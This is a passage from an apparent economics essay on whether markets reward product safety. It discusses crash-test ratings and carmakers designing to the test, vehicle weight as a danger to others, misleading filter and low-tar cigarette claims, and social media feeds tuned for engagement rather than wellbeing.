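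The Patriot's small loss, though, suggests that a good rating can help a car more than a bad one hurts it. Part of the reason may be that five small SUVs got the lowest rating, so even if all the Forester's new customers came from those five, each would have lost only a few. Buyers are also less likely to hear about a bad rating, since dealers won't advertise it.

Bad ratings seem to have had little effect on car sales in India either. In 2014 Global NCAP, a UK non-profit that promotes independent crash testing, gave zero stars to five popular cars. *Car sales growth drives over failure in crash test* (Modi, 2016) reported that sales of the Ford Figo and Tata Nano still grew, while growth for the Maruti Suzuki Alto was flat. Sales of the Hyundai i10 and Volkswagen Polo fell, but Modi attributed this to a newer Hyundai model and to Volkswagen's emissions scandal. An industry analyst told Modi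 that the ratings had "no impact in the mass market".

The Indian figures do not show what sales would have been without the ratings, so a bad rating could have slowed a car's sales growth without stopping it. The zero-star cars also competed with one another, and a buyer who could only afford a small car and learned that five of them had scored zero would have had little reason to switch from one to another. Ratings can shift sales towards safer cars only if a car within the buyer's budget has a better rating.

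### Designing to the test

The clearest response to crash ratings has come from carmakers. *Do Vehicle Crash Tests Save Lives?* (2014), a conference paper, found that makers knew the IIHS would begin frontal tests in 1995 and redesigned unusually many models that year. Among cars designed before 1995, newer designs did no better in the tests than older ones. After 1995, each year's redesigns tended to do better than the last, and fewer of their drivers died in head-on collisions. The paper attributes about a fifth of the fall in such deaths between 1991 and 2011 to this trend. Other improvements that began around 1995 could account for some of that share, but the timing fits the tests well.

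The same thing happened with later tests. In 2012 the IIHS introduced the "small overlap" test, in which only the driver's-side quarter of the car's front hits a barrier at 40 mph. Liu and colleagues report that the average car was rated marginal at first. By 2016, 13 makers had changed the structure of 97 models, and nearly three-quarters of those then earned a good rating, according to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016).

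The IIHS then crash-tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had good ratings on the driver's side. Only the Hyundai Tucson would have earned a good rating there. The Toyota RAV4 would have rated poor, because the crash pushed its structure up to 13 inches further into the cabin than on the driver's side, and its door opened. The RAV4 and one other SUV had visibly different structures on the two sides. Two more looked symmetrical but probably had hidden reinforcement on the driver's side only.

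Makers had some excuse for favoring the driver's side. Every car on the road has a driver, and the IIHS had itself encouraged makers to fix that side first if that meant they could improve more cars quickly. But a further check suggests that makers strengthened whichever sides were tested. The IIHS crashed the RAV4 and the Honda CR-V on the passenger's side in its older test, which covers 40 percent of the car's width, and both did well. Countries that drive on the left run that older test on the other side of the car, so makers selling worldwide had a reason to strengthen both sides. Only the IIHS ran the small overlap test, so makers had no similar reason to strengthen the passenger's side for it.

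Carmakers responded once they knew the passenger's side would be rated. The IIHS began rating it in 2017, and no car in an early group had a poor or marginal structure. "Clearly, some manufacturers were paying attention," an IIHS engineer said in *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (The Truth About Cars, 2017). But Liu and colleagues found that 2017 models averaged 2.3 on a four-point scale for the passenger's side, compared with 3.4 for the driver's.

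A rating also stops rewarding further improvement once most cars have the top score, because buyers can no longer use it to tell cars apart. In its press release *NHTSA Delays Updates to the Five-Star Safety Rating Program*, the National Consumers League calls the government's five-star rating "a mere participation trophy" because nearly all makers earn four or five stars. The rating criteria must therefore keep getting stricter to reward improvement, which gives makers a reason to lobby the people who set them.

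### Coarse scores and fine ones

Grades and awards reward a maker only for reaching a threshold. Suppose the $300 device from the first section moves the door pillar 1 cm further from the driver. In a car that would otherwise measure 12 cm, it raises the structural rating from acceptable to good and may win the car an award, but a car that already measures 15 cm gets neither a better grade nor an award from it. Makers seem to design with these thresholds in mind. Liu and colleagues found that measurements of the pillar and of how far the dummy's ribs bend cluster just on the better side of them.

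This is why they think a finer score would save lives. To build one, they combined measurements from the IIHS's frontal and side tests with records of driver deaths and estimated how well each car protects a typical driver. They estimate that driving habits alone make people who drive award-winning cars about 22 percent less likely to die, and the score excludes that effect. They then simulated what people would buy if this continuous score replaced the award.

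Some award-winning cars turned out to be less safe than buyers had thought, and their sales fell by as much as half. Sales of some cars without an award rose by as much as half. This switching reduced deaths by 7.4 percent, the figure given in the first section, or about 1,850 a year once the new purchases had replaced all the older cars on the road. When prices could adjust, deaths fell by only 5.2 percent, because makers of the less safe cars cut their prices and kept some of their customers. Keeping a simple award but giving it to the cars with the best continuous scores would reduce deaths by 3.8 percent, about half of the 7.4 percent, without requiring buyers to read a finer scale.

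The rest is more doubtful because the simulation assumes that buyers would respond to small differences on a continuous scale in proportion to their response to the award, yet the same buyers appear to ignore the four-point grades the IIHS already publishes. The simulation also holds car designs fixed, although a threshold can push a maker just below it to improve safety more than a finer score would, while giving makers well above it no reason to go further. Liu and colleagues calculate that award-winning cars would have to lose about 24 percent of their safety advantage over other cars to cancel out the benefit, which they consider implausibly large.

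### Weight and harm to others

Frontal crash ratings don't account for differences in weight between cars. Driving a car into a fixed barrier imitates a collision with another car of the same weight, so NHTSA tells buyers to compare its overall scores only between cars of the same class within 250 pounds of each other. The 2,400-pound Chevrolet Spark was a Top Safety Pick for 2015 and the 5,900-pound Ford Expedition EL was not, but the Ford's occupants would probably be safer if the two collided head-on.

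The Ford's extra weight protects its occupants partly by putting the people in the Chevrolet at greater risk. Anderson and Auffhammer (2011), in *Pounds that Kill*, studied police reports from eight states, covering 4.8 million vehicles in two-vehicle collisions. Being hit by a vehicle 1,000 pounds heavier raised the chance of a death in the struck vehicle by 47 percent. This is probably not because drivers of heavy vehicles crash harder, since weight did not predict deaths when two vehicles of equal weight collided, and the estimate barely changed when the extra weight came from passengers.

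Economists describe the result as an arms race. A buyer who chooses a heavier car than other people have gains some protection but makes those people less safe. If everyone buys a heavier car, nobody gains a weight advantage, but they have all paid for more steel and fuel. In a summary of their work for Access Magazine, Anderson and Auffhammer call added weight a "zero sum game" for safety, since the driver's gain is about as large as the harm to others. A market can therefore reward a carmaker for selling safety to its customers without making the roads any safer.

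The law only partly makes the owner of a heavy car pay for the extra danger, because a driver is liable only if he was negligent, and few drivers could pay for a death. Anderson and Auffhammer note that 44 states set minimum insurance at $25,000 or less per injured person, when the US government valued a statistical life at $5.8 million.

The National Academies recommended giving car buyers more information about weight, but Duong and Scott argue that this could do harm. They simulated a rating that counted a car's weight as well as its test results. An extra 1,000 pounds would improve a model's rating enough to raise demand for it by about 20 percent, on top of buyers' existing taste for large cars. For every 100 pounds that the average car on the road gained, buyers would choose cars 7 pounds heavier in response. The added danger to others would cost about $213 million a year.

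These numbers are rough. The 20 percent figure is not statistically significant at the usual level, and it depends on what looks like a large overestimate of how much award-winning cars reduce deaths. A smaller estimate would make the simulated effect of weight bigger. But whatever the exact figures, if a rating rewards something that protects the buyer by endangering others, better-informed buyers can make everyone else worse off.

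Newer evidence suggests that accurate information about weight might also deter some buyers from choosing very heavy vehicles. IIHS's *Supersizing vehicles offers minimal safety benefits* (2025) examined crashes between vehicles one to four years old. For cars below the average weight of 4,000 pounds, an extra 500 pounds was associated with 17 fewer driver deaths per million vehicles a year, and about one more death in the cars they hit. For pickups above the average weight, it was associated with at most one fewer driver death and seven more deaths in other cars. Someone who buys a very heavy pickup for protection is therefore mostly mistaken, and its last thousand pounds would do little to improve an accurate safety rating. Duong and Scott's simulation does not account for these diminishing benefits.

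Carmakers have reduced some of the danger their vehicles pose to people in other cars, even though their customers didn't pay them to. They began changing the fronts of SUVs and pickups in 2009, under a voluntary agreement that the IIHS helped broker, so that in a crash these vehicles would hit a car's crumple zone instead of riding over it. In 2011–16, people in cars were 90 percent more likely to die in a crash with an SUV over 5,000 pounds than in a crash with another car. By 2017–22, the difference had fallen to 20 percent. The insurers that fund the IIHS may have had more reason than any car buyer to want this change, because they pay claims for people in both vehicles.

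Pedestrians have even less influence on which cars people buy. Large vehicles are more dangerous to them, partly because a tall front end hits people higher on the body, according to IIHS's *Vehicle size and weight*. In 2024 NHTSA decided to add pedestrian protection to its ratings programme from the 2026 model year, but later postponed the change to 2027. Claims Journal's *NHTSA Agrees to Industry Request to Delay New Car Rating Updates* (2025) reported that the main carmakers' group had complained that the agency had not published its test procedures.

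A separate pedestrian score would measure the risk to other people, which many buyers might not pay to reduce. A rating body could instead require pedestrian protection for the award that buyers use to judge their own safety. Buyers seeking to protect themselves would then also reward carmakers for protecting pedestrians, although the award would be a slightly less reliable guide to how safe they would be in the car.

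## Filters, low tar and the sale of apparent safety in cigarettes

Smokers in the 1950s had no equivalent of the independent crash-test results that car buyers can look up. Lung cancer takes decades to develop, so a smoker who changed brands to protect himself could not tell whether the change had helped, and for a long time scientists could not tell him either. The cigarette market therefore shows what companies sell when buyers want safety but cannot check whether they are getting it.

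### The cancer reports and the fall in sales

Studies from 1950 and 1952 found that a disproportionate number of lung cancer patients were smokers. In 1953 researchers produced cancers in mice by painting their backs with tar, the sticky residue of tobacco smoke. The popular press reported these findings, and US cigarette sales per person fell by 2.8 percent in 1953 and 6.1 percent in 1954. Calfee (1985), in *Cigarette Advertising, Health Information and Regulation Before 1970*, found no comparable two-year fall before or since, apart from one that followed a tax rise in 1983. Calfee was an economist at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices advertising, and his paper is mostly an attack on the agency's record.

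He thinks the cigarette companies caused much of the fall themselves, by reminding smokers in their advertising that they had something to fear. Lorillard launched its filtered Kent brand in 1952, promising "real health protection". Liggett & Myers called its L&M filter "just what the doctor ordered", and Philip Morris claimed that its brand "Takes the Fear Out of Smoking".

Cigarette makers shared an interest in keeping quiet about harm, as Dranove and Jin pointed out, but Calfee explains why some of them advertised it anyway. If an alarming advertisement makes 1,000 smokers quit and persuades another 200 to switch to the advertiser's brand, a company with 6 percent of the market loses about 60 customers and gains 200. A company with 30 percent loses about 300 and gains the same 200, so it does better to keep quiet. The two largest companies, American Tobacco and R.J. Reynolds, had 59 percent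 of the market between them in 1952 and avoided such advertising. The four smaller ones all used it. Philip Morris once toned down its advertisements, but returned to alarming ones when its sales faltered. Brown & Williamson, which depended most on filters, was the only one of the six whose sales rose in 1954.

It is harder to say how much of the fall in sales came from the advertising and how much from the news. Calfee points out that much stronger evidence against smoking appeared in 1957, after the frightening advertisements had stopped, and that sales rose anyway. But by then a worried smoker could easily switch to filter cigarettes instead of quitting, and few had thought of switching in 1952. So sales might have followed the same path even if the advertisements had frightened nobody.

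### Filters that did little filtering

About 0.5 percent of the cigarettes made in the United States in 1950 had filters. Time reported that L&M went on sale in 1953 for about 9 cents a pack more than regular cigarettes, so some smokers were willing to pay extra for a filter. Filter cigarettes had 10 percent of the market in 1954, 28 percent in 1956 and about half by 1960. According to *Illusion of filtration*, a study of tobacco industry documents, unfiltered cigarettes fell to 36 percent of the market in 1965, 5 percent in 1990 and 0.2 percent in 2021.

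Filters sold much better than Ford's seat belts, perhaps because they cost little and required no effort from smokers. But unlike the belts, most filters of the time did not work. When Consumer Reports tested cigarettes in early 1953, most of the filtered brands produced roughly 20 percent more nicotine than unfiltered ones, partly because the filtered cigarettes were longer.

Kent was an exception, as its smoke had about half the nicotine of the leading brands and much less tar. But until 1956, Lorillard made the filter with crocidolite, a form of asbestos. Smokers who chose Kent for their health were buying the brand that did best in published tests, and the tests measured only tar and nicotine. These smokers could not have known that the filter contained a cause of cancer.

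In September 1954 the FTC told cigarette manufacturers that it would no longer accept health claims without scientific proof, and a year later it published formal guidelines. Companies could still advertise that a cigarette had a filter, how the filter was built and how the smoke tasted, but they could not easily advertise how much the filter removed. Lorillard switched Kent's advertising to taste and weakened the filter. By 1955, Kent's nicotine had risen fourfold and its tar sixfold. Tests in 1957 found that filtered Kents produced more tar and nicotine than Lorillard's own unfiltered Old Golds, and that Reynolds' filtered Winstons produced more than its unfiltered Camels.

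Filter cigarettes kept gaining customers throughout. Smokers could see that a cigarette had a filter but not what the filter removed, so a weak filter attracted worried smokers about as well as a strong one, and it let more flavour through. In the earlier model's terms, buyers were paying for a fall in risk, d, that was often close to zero.

### The tar derby

This changed in 1957, when Consumer Reports and Reader's Digest began regularly publishing tar and nicotine figures, which let buyers compare brands. A congressional hearing also drew attention to filter cigarettes that produced more tar than unfiltered ones. Ernst Wynder, who had led some of the first studies of smoking and cancer, told Congress that a 40 percent cut in tar and nicotine was feasible and would probably reduce the risk of cancer.

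Manufacturers responded within months. Lorillard improved Kent's filter and ran advertisements with bar graphs comparing it with its rivals. Marlboro advertised "22% less tar, 34% less nicotine". The nicotine in the average cigarette sold fell 40 percent, from about 3.0 mg in 1955 to 1.8 mg in 1959, and Calfee's sources assumed that tar fell roughly in proportion. Even unfiltered brands improved. A few years earlier, the FTC had concluded after long litigation that such reductions were technically impossible.

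The FTC ended this competition, which became known as the "tar derby". In late 1959 it told manufacturers that it would treat any mention of low tar as a health claim. They would need evidence that lower tar benefited smokers, which only long studies of smokers could provide. In February 1960 the FTC announced that the companies had agreed to drop tar and nicotine from their advertising. Liggett changed the slogan for its new Duke brand from "lowest in tars" to "designed with your taste in mind". One advertiser complained that the restriction was like building a better mousetrap and being forbidden to "mention mice or traps". In 1963 Reader's Digest found that tar and nicotine in filter cigarettes had hardly changed in two years. The FTC reversed its policy in 1966 and began publishing its own tar and nicotine figures in 1967.

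Calfee concludes that competition had spread health information, produced reliable measurements and made cigarettes cleaner without government help. He also concludes that the FTC's restrictions harmed smokers and may have helped the manufacturers as a group. His account is one of the best historical cases for the view that markets reward safety if regulators let companies talk about it.

Peeler, in a history of the FTC's test, attributes the tar derby to the lack of a standard method of measurement. Calfee reasonably replies that the magazines used established laboratories and that the manufacturers' own methods were similar or better. But the FTC alone may not have stopped the fall in tar. *Tobacco*, a 1960 article in Time, reported that Liggett was redesigning Duke because "most people don't like that heavy a filter", and that sales of unfiltered Camels had risen 3 percent the year before,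 after six years of decline. Some smokers were apparently losing interest in low tar before the FTC acted. The industry may also have been about to give up the frightening advertisements of 1952–54 anyway, since they were already becoming rarer by the summer of 1954, before the FTC contacted the companies.

A more serious problem is that Calfee measures the benefit to smokers by the tar in the smoke rather than by how much disease they got, which depended on how they smoked the new cigarettes.

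### A machine that did not smoke like a person

The FTC measured tar with a machine that smoked every cigarette the same way, taking a two-second, 35 ml puff once a minute until the cigarette had burned down to a fixed length. Industry researchers had chosen these settings arbitrarily in 1936, when nearly all cigarettes were alike and had no filter. The average tar yield of US cigarettes on this test, weighted by sales, fell from 21.6 mg in 1968 to 12.0 mg in 1997, according to the National Cancer Institute's *Risks Associated with Smoking Cigarettes with Low Machine-Measured Yields* (2001).

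The most important design change was adding small holes to the paper around the filter. Suppose a cigarette yields 16 mg of tar on the testing machine, and the maker adds enough holes that half of each puff is fresh air. The machine now records roughly 8 mg, and the maker can sell the cigarette as "light", a label brands generally used for anything between about 6 and 15 mg. But smokers can easily cover the holes with their lips or fingers, while the machine leaves them open. A smoker who covers them all gets roughly the original 16 mg, as does one who leaves them open and draws in twice as much of the diluted smoke.

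Makers could also lower the measured tar by making the cigarette burn faster between puffs, so that the machine took fewer puffs. Twelve popular Canadian brands went from 9.8 puffs per cigarette to 8.8 between 1969 and 1974, while their measured tar fell by 14 percent. Makers could also lengthen the paper wrapped around the filter so that it covered some of the tobacco. The machine stopped 3 mm short of this paper, but a person could go on smoking the tobacco underneath.

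Smokers had a strong reason to get round these changes because they were addicted to nicotine. People who switch to a cigarette with a lower rating take larger, deeper or more frequent puffs, block the holes, or smoke more cigarettes, which researchers call compensation. Some do it immediately, and others learn over time. Brands with a machine rating of 0.1 mg of nicotine still contained between 8.7 and 11.2 mg in their tobacco, about the same as the average American brand. Among ordinary smokers, researchers found little or no relation between the rating of their cigarettes and the level in their blood of cotinine, a substance the body makes from nicotine.

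Tar and nicotine come in the same smoke, so a smoker who keeps his nicotine intake constant still takes in most of the tar he did before. In official machine measurements, tar fell by 44 percent between 1968 and 1997 and nicotine by 34 percent, so tar per milligram of nicotine fell only from 16.0 mg to 13.5 mg. Such a smoker would therefore have cut his tar by about 16 percent, even if the machine's ratio of tar to nicotine matched that of the smoke he inhaled.

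The National Cancer Institute found that the companies knew by 1961 that smokers compensate for reduced nicotine, and designed cigarettes to allow it. When the companies made cigarettes that delivered less nicotine to smokers, people stopped buying them. So they developed cigarettes that produced very little nicotine in machine tests but let a determined smoker get as much as he wanted. In 1975 Philip Morris tested Marlboro and Marlboro Lights on actual smokers, who got the same amount of tar and nicotine from both.

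Carmakers also designed for the crash test when they strengthened only the driver's side of their cars. But the driver was still better protected, because a person in a crash behaves much like a dummy. A smoking machine is a poor stand-in for smokers because they will change how they smoke until they get the nicotine the product was supposed to remove.

### Whether light cigarettes reduced disease

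Early studies in several populations seemed to show that filtered and low-tar cigarettes were safer, since their smokers had less lung cancer than other smokers. But lung cancer deaths in the United States kept rising as these cigarettes took over the market. Deaths among white men did not peak until 1990, and deaths among women were still rising in 2001, although women were more likely than men to smoke low-tar brands. The American Cancer Society ran two large studies of smokers more than twenty years apart. Smokers in the second study used cigarettes with much less measured tar, yet their risk of lung cancer was higher than in the first, even after adjustment for how much and how long they had smoked.

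The National Cancer Institute suggests two reasons the early studies may have been misleading. People who choose low-tar cigarettes often worry about their health and may be more likely to quit later, which would make their cigarettes look safer. Many studies also compared people who smoked the same number of cigarettes a day. If switching to a light brand makes someone smoke 25 a day instead of 20, comparing him with other people who smoke 25 hides part of the harm. The Institute concluded that fifty years of changes in cigarette design had brought no demonstrable benefit to public health.

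Later evidence supports this for light cigarettes. Healio's *Lung cancer risk 40% greater in unfiltered cigarette smokers* (2019) reported on an analysis of people in a large US lung cancer screening trial, which found that smokers of light and ultralight cigarettes were as likely to die of lung cancer as smokers of regular ones.

The evidence on filters themselves is more favourable. In the same trial, smokers of unfiltered cigarettes were nearly twice as likely to die of lung cancer as smokers of filtered ones, and 30 percent more likely to die of any cause, according to the American Thoracic Society's *Smoking Unfiltered Cigarettes Appear to Double Risk of Lung Cancer Death* (2019). By then, few people smoked unfiltered cigarettes, and those who did may have differed from other smokers in many ways. But *Systematic review with meta-analysis of the epidemiological evidence in the 1900s*,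 which covers decades when unfiltered cigarettes were common, also found that people who had smoked only filtered cigarettes had 31 percent less lung cancer than those who had smoked only unfiltered ones. The review, co-written by Peter Lee, who has long advised tobacco companies, disputes the Institute's view that compensation explains the difference.

It seems likely that filtered cigarettes were slightly less harmful than unfiltered ones, and that light brands were no safer than regular ones. Even on the favourable estimate, most of the danger remains. If smoking unfiltered cigarettes multiplies a person's risk of lung cancer by 20, a 31 percent reduction would still leave it about 14 times as high as a non-smoker's.

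Some writers think light cigarettes may have helped a little. Reason's *More Co-Conspirators in the Light Cigarette 'Fraud'* argues that most studies find only partial compensation, so people who switch still take in less nicotine than before. But the Institute found that compensation was more complete the longer people had to adapt, and that it appeared to be total among smokers who chose to switch.

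Calfee argues that compensation mattered less in the 1950s, when makers lowered tar by changing the tobacco and trapping particles in the filter, before they relied on air holes. This is plausible, but smokers could still take bigger puffs or light another cigarette. Camel's advertisements at the time used the line "Are you smoking more now but enjoying it less?" Calfee also notes that nicotine consumption per person fell during the tar derby, although people bought more cigarettes. But this figure is the number of cigarettes multiplied by the nicotine a machine measured per cigarette, so it would miss any change in how people puffed.

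His criticism of the FTC is stronger on the advertisements of 1952–54. Quitting reduces disease, and some people probably quit because those advertisements frightened them. The tar figures may have discouraged quitting. The Institute found that manufacturers aimed low-tar brands at smokers who were thinking of quitting, and that many smokers switched to them instead of quitting or as a step towards it. A cigarette that looked safer left a smoker who would otherwise have quit worse off, even if it was no more dangerous than his old one.

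The FTC withdrew its approval of the machine test in 2008 because its figures were "relatively poor predictors" of what smokers took in, according to the Federal Register (2008). By then a federal court had found the main companies liable under racketeering law, partly for how they had sold light cigarettes. The industry had once agreed to stop advertising tar figures, but the four largest manufacturers all objected to the withdrawal. Philip Morris warned of another tar derby, in which each company would use its own test.

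### Safer cigarettes that failed or never went on sale

Cigarette companies also worked on products that might actually have been safer. Their internal documents describe filters that removed specific poisons and catalysts that destroyed some cancer-causing substances. In 1968, scientists at an industry research conference distinguished between a "health reassurance" cigarette and one that would cause less disease. The National Cancer Institute found that companies mostly made the first kind. Because the companies publicly denied that smoking caused any disease, they could not advertise a brand as less likely to cause disease.

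Liggett came closest to selling the second kind. It started its XA project in 1968, spent $14 million on it and judged it a success in 1979, according to SourceWatch, a wiki about corporate influence. XA used palladium and magnesium nitrate to change how the tobacco burned, and its tar did not cause tumours when researchers painted it on mice. Nobody smoked XA for long enough to show whether it would have prevented cancer in people.

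Liggett never sold the cigarette. One of its former lawyers testified that a lawyer for Brown & Williamson had warned of consequences if the project went ahead, according to a press report reposted by the Media Awareness Project. He had heard this from a colleague who died in 1985, and he sometimes seemed unsure whether to call the warning a threat. Liggett's executives also had their own reason to stop, because a safer cigarette would imply that their other cigarettes were dangerous.

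This fits Calfee's theory poorly, because by 1979 Liggett was one of the smallest of the major companies and so had the most to gain by frightening its competitors' customers. The difference from 1952 was probably the greater legal danger. In the earlier model, L (the damages avoided by being safer) could have been negative for Liggett, because a successful XA would have given people with lung cancer better evidence against every other cigarette Liggett had sold.

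In October 1988, R.J. Reynolds began test-marketing a cigarette called Premier in three American cities. Its carbon tip heated the tobacco without burning it, so it produced very little tar. Reynolds withdrew it within about five months. Smokers disliked the taste and smell and found it hard to light and to draw on. Reynolds advertised "cleaner" smoke and avoided saying that Premier was safer, and medical groups asked the government to regulate it as a drug. It is hard to know whether a health claim would have saved Premier, but it probably would not have persuaded smokers who disliked their first pack to buy a second.

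### Products that replaced cigarettes

Smokers have switched to less harmful products in large numbers when those products gave them enough nicotine in a form they liked. For example, the US Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking found that pipe and cigar smokers had much less lung cancer than cigarette smokers. *Obsolete tobacco control themes can be hazardous to public health* recounts that the Surgeon General and the head of the American Medical Association, doctors with nothing to sell, advised people who could not give up tobacco to switch to pipes or cigars, and that cigar sales boomed.

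Swedish snus is a moist ground tobacco that users put under the lip. Because it produces no smoke, it carries far less risk of lung cancer than cigarettes do. Swedish men took it up widely from the 1970s without an official health claim, in a country where snus was familiar and cost less than cigarettes. Sweden now has the lowest smoking rate in the European Union, which bans the sale of snus in every other member state.

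American experience also suggests that health claims influence buyers less than the product itself does. In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed Swedish Match to state that using its General snus instead of cigarettes lowers the risk of several diseases, including lung cancer, but few American smokers took up the snus. The same company sold Zyn, a small white pouch containing nicotine but no tobacco leaf, without any such claim. Zyn came in flavours such as mint and did not stain or require spitting. Its American sales rose from about 385 million cans in 2023 to about 580 million in 2024. In January 2025 the FDA authorised the sale of 20 Zyn products, the first pouches it had authorised, but this did not give the company permission to call them safer.

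Heated tobacco works much like Premier, but with a battery in place of the burning carbon. Philip Morris International introduced its IQOS device in one Japanese city in 2014 and across the country in 2016. Cigarette sales in Japan, which had been declining slowly, fell from about 183 billion in the 2015 financial year to about 99 billion in 2020. Not all of this drop was due to heated tobacco, since Japan also raised tobacco taxes and restricted smoking indoors. IQOS also had advantages other than apparent safety. Japan taxed heated tobacco less than cigarettes, and it left less smell in a small flat. Shops also could not sell nicotine e-cigarettes, its most obvious competitor, because Japan treats the nicotine liquid as a medicine.

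The health benefit is less certain than the change in sales. Heated tobacco produces lower levels of many of the harmful substances in cigarette smoke, but so did light cigarettes in machine tests. Only long studies of users will show how much disease heated tobacco prevents. In 2020, the FDA let Philip Morris advertise that switching completely to IQOS reduces exposure to harmful chemicals, but not that it reduces the risk of disease.

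There is better evidence that e-cigarettes help people stop smoking. The psychologist Peter Hajek and his colleagues randomly assigned 886 British smokers who wanted to quit to use either e-cigarettes or nicotine replacements such as patches and gum, with counselling for both groups. After a year, 18 percent of the e-cigarette group had stopped smoking, compared with 10 percent of the other group. Most of those who had stopped with e-cigarettes were still using them, so they had switched to a source of nicotine that was probably much less harmful.

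But the value of d depends on what the buyer would otherwise have done. An e-cigarette reduces the risk to someone who would have smoked and raises it for someone who would have used nothing, and a company earns the same from both. In 2019, more than a quarter of American high-school students said they had used an e-cigarette in the past month, and most of them were not trying to quit smoking. Past-month use had fallen to about 8 percent by 2024. The FDA ordered Juul, the brand most associated with teenage use, off the market in 2022 but suspended the order within weeks. In July 2025 it authorised Juul's tobacco and menthol versions on the grounds that they helped adult smokers switch.

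## Social media: wellbeing against time spent

Smokers who believed a cigarette was safer could pay more for it, as the first buyers of L&M's filters did. People who use Facebook, Instagram, TikTok or YouTube mostly pay nothing. Advertisers pay to reach them, and the companies earn more when people see more advertisements. A change that helps users spend less time on a platform can therefore cost the company money, even if those users would have paid for it.

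### How attention becomes revenue

Social media companies judge their products largely by engagement, which is how much people use a service, as measured by time spent, clicks, messages and return visits. The software that fills a person's feed chooses posts by predicting engagement. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that in April 2023 Twitter's software predicted ten kinds of reaction to each tweet, such as whether the user would reply or linger on it for two minutes. Companies focus on engagement because their business depends on users viewing or clicking on as many ads as possible, according to an economist writing for ProMarket (2025).

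A platform's advertising revenue is roughly

users × time per user × ads per hour × price per ad.

Suppose a change cuts time per user by 5 percent and affects nothing else. Each user now brings in 95 percent as much revenue, so the company needs about 5.3 percent more users to earn what it did before (1 / 0.95 ≈ 1.053). If the change cut time by 20 percent, the company would need 25 percent more users. It could also make up the loss by charging more per ad, if advertisers thought the remaining time was worth more to them.

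A car maker can charge for an improvement that buyers value, but a user who would pay $5 a month for a calmer feed has no way to pay a free service for it. The company gains only if the calmer feed keeps her as a user for longer or leads her to bring in friends, and it loses if the feed satisfies her in ten minutes instead of twenty.

### What people click on and what they want

Engagement would be a reasonable guide to users' interests if people engaged most with what they valued. Milli and colleagues tested this in February 2023 with 806 American Twitter users. For each user they collected the ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown first and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order.

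Users wanted to see the tweets chosen by Twitter's ranking slightly more than those in the plain chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations overall. But they wanted the ranking's political tweets less than the chronological feed's, by 0.18 standard deviations. The ranked tweets were angrier and made readers angrier, though also a little happier. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranking, so the company had a commercial reason to keep it.

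Ranking by what people say they want has problems of its own. When Milli and colleagues put the tweets that users had rated highest at the top, the feed became less angry, mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the user's political opponents. Hostility towards those opponents stayed about the same. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, and a platform with thousands might do better.

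*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) tests more directly what a platform loses by making its feed healthier. The study recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter ads, to install a browser extension. For six weeks, the extension hid any text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube that about three in ten people would call toxic from half of the participants, without notifying them. This removed 7 percent of the posts, comments and replies they would have seen.

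Their time on Facebook fell by 1.3 minutes a day, or 9.2 percent. They saw 2.3 fewer ads a day there, a fall of 27 percent, and 6 percent fewer ads on Twitter. At the 2022 price of $6.72 per thousand views, 2.3 ads are worth about 1.5 cents, so Facebook would lose roughly $5.60 a year per user. It would have to charge 37 percent more for each remaining ad to recover even this small sum.

Some of the lost time went to other companies. Treated users spent 1.8 more minutes a day on related websites where the extension hid nothing, mainly other social media such as Reddit. If only one platform cleaned up its feed, it might therefore lose some of its users' time to rivals.

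The researchers also ran a survey experiment with 4,120 people to find out why toxic posts hold attention. People who saw more toxic posts were 18 percent more likely to open the comments, apparently out of curiosity. There was some evidence that people wanted more money to read hateful posts again than to read similar neutral ones, but they did not mind posts that merely contained swearing. People may therefore engage more with posts they would pay to avoid, and a company that treats clicks as approval will misjudge what they want.

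The browser experiment probably overstates how much a platform would lose in the long run by hiding toxic posts. Its participants already used these sites heavily, so it left out people whom abuse had driven away. It also changed the feed for only a few hundred people, while everyone else posted as before. The treated users' own posts became 25 to 30 percent less toxic, so if a platform hid toxic posts from everyone, people would probably write fewer of them.

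Other experiments suggest that the loss of engagement depends on the platform. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports two trials with 200,000 users of Nextdoor, a network for neighbours. Making offensive content less visible had no significant effect on how often people visited or how much they read. People may use Nextdoor to find a plumber or a lost cat and care less about arguments.

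*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) reports an experiment in which treated users saw 27 percent fewer toxic posts. The platform lost one rupee of advertising revenue for every 2.5 toxic posts a user avoided. Users without the treatment saw 19 such posts a month, so the platform lost about two rupees per treated user per month. Treated users also looked for toxic material to share, which undid part of the benefit.

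*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative feed rankings on 9,386 people for six months around the 2024 US election. Some moved constructive posts up the feed, and one added news from reliable outlets. On average, the new rankings cut daily use of Facebook by 0.37 minutes and of Reddit by 0.2 minutes, but raised daily use of X by 0.32 minutes. It seems that X's existing ranking did not maximize time spent, and that X could have improved its feed without reducing use.

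But these rankings mainly benefited people other than the user. They slightly reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties. They had no detectable effect on users' own wellbeing, and users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. Users would therefore have little reason to reward a platform for adopting them.

### Use that people regret

The experiments described so far changed the content of the feed, but many users complain about how much time they spend on it. In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tried to measure how much of that time people would rather not spend. They recruited about 2,000 American adults and tracked their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers for about twelve weeks. Some participants could set themselves daily time limits that were hard to override. Although they weren't paid to do so, 78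 percent of them set limits that restricted their use, and use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent.

On average, participants would give up $4.20 for three weeks' access to the limits, so there is some demand for a product that restrains its user. The company that loses the 22 minutes of use can't easily collect the $4.20, so makers of blocking apps mostly meet this demand.

Another group received $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. They used the apps 56 minutes a day less during that period, and still used them 19 minutes a day less in the three weeks after the payments stopped. The apps seem to be habit-forming, which makes it more expensive for a platform to limit use, because a user who spends less time this month will probably spend less next month too.

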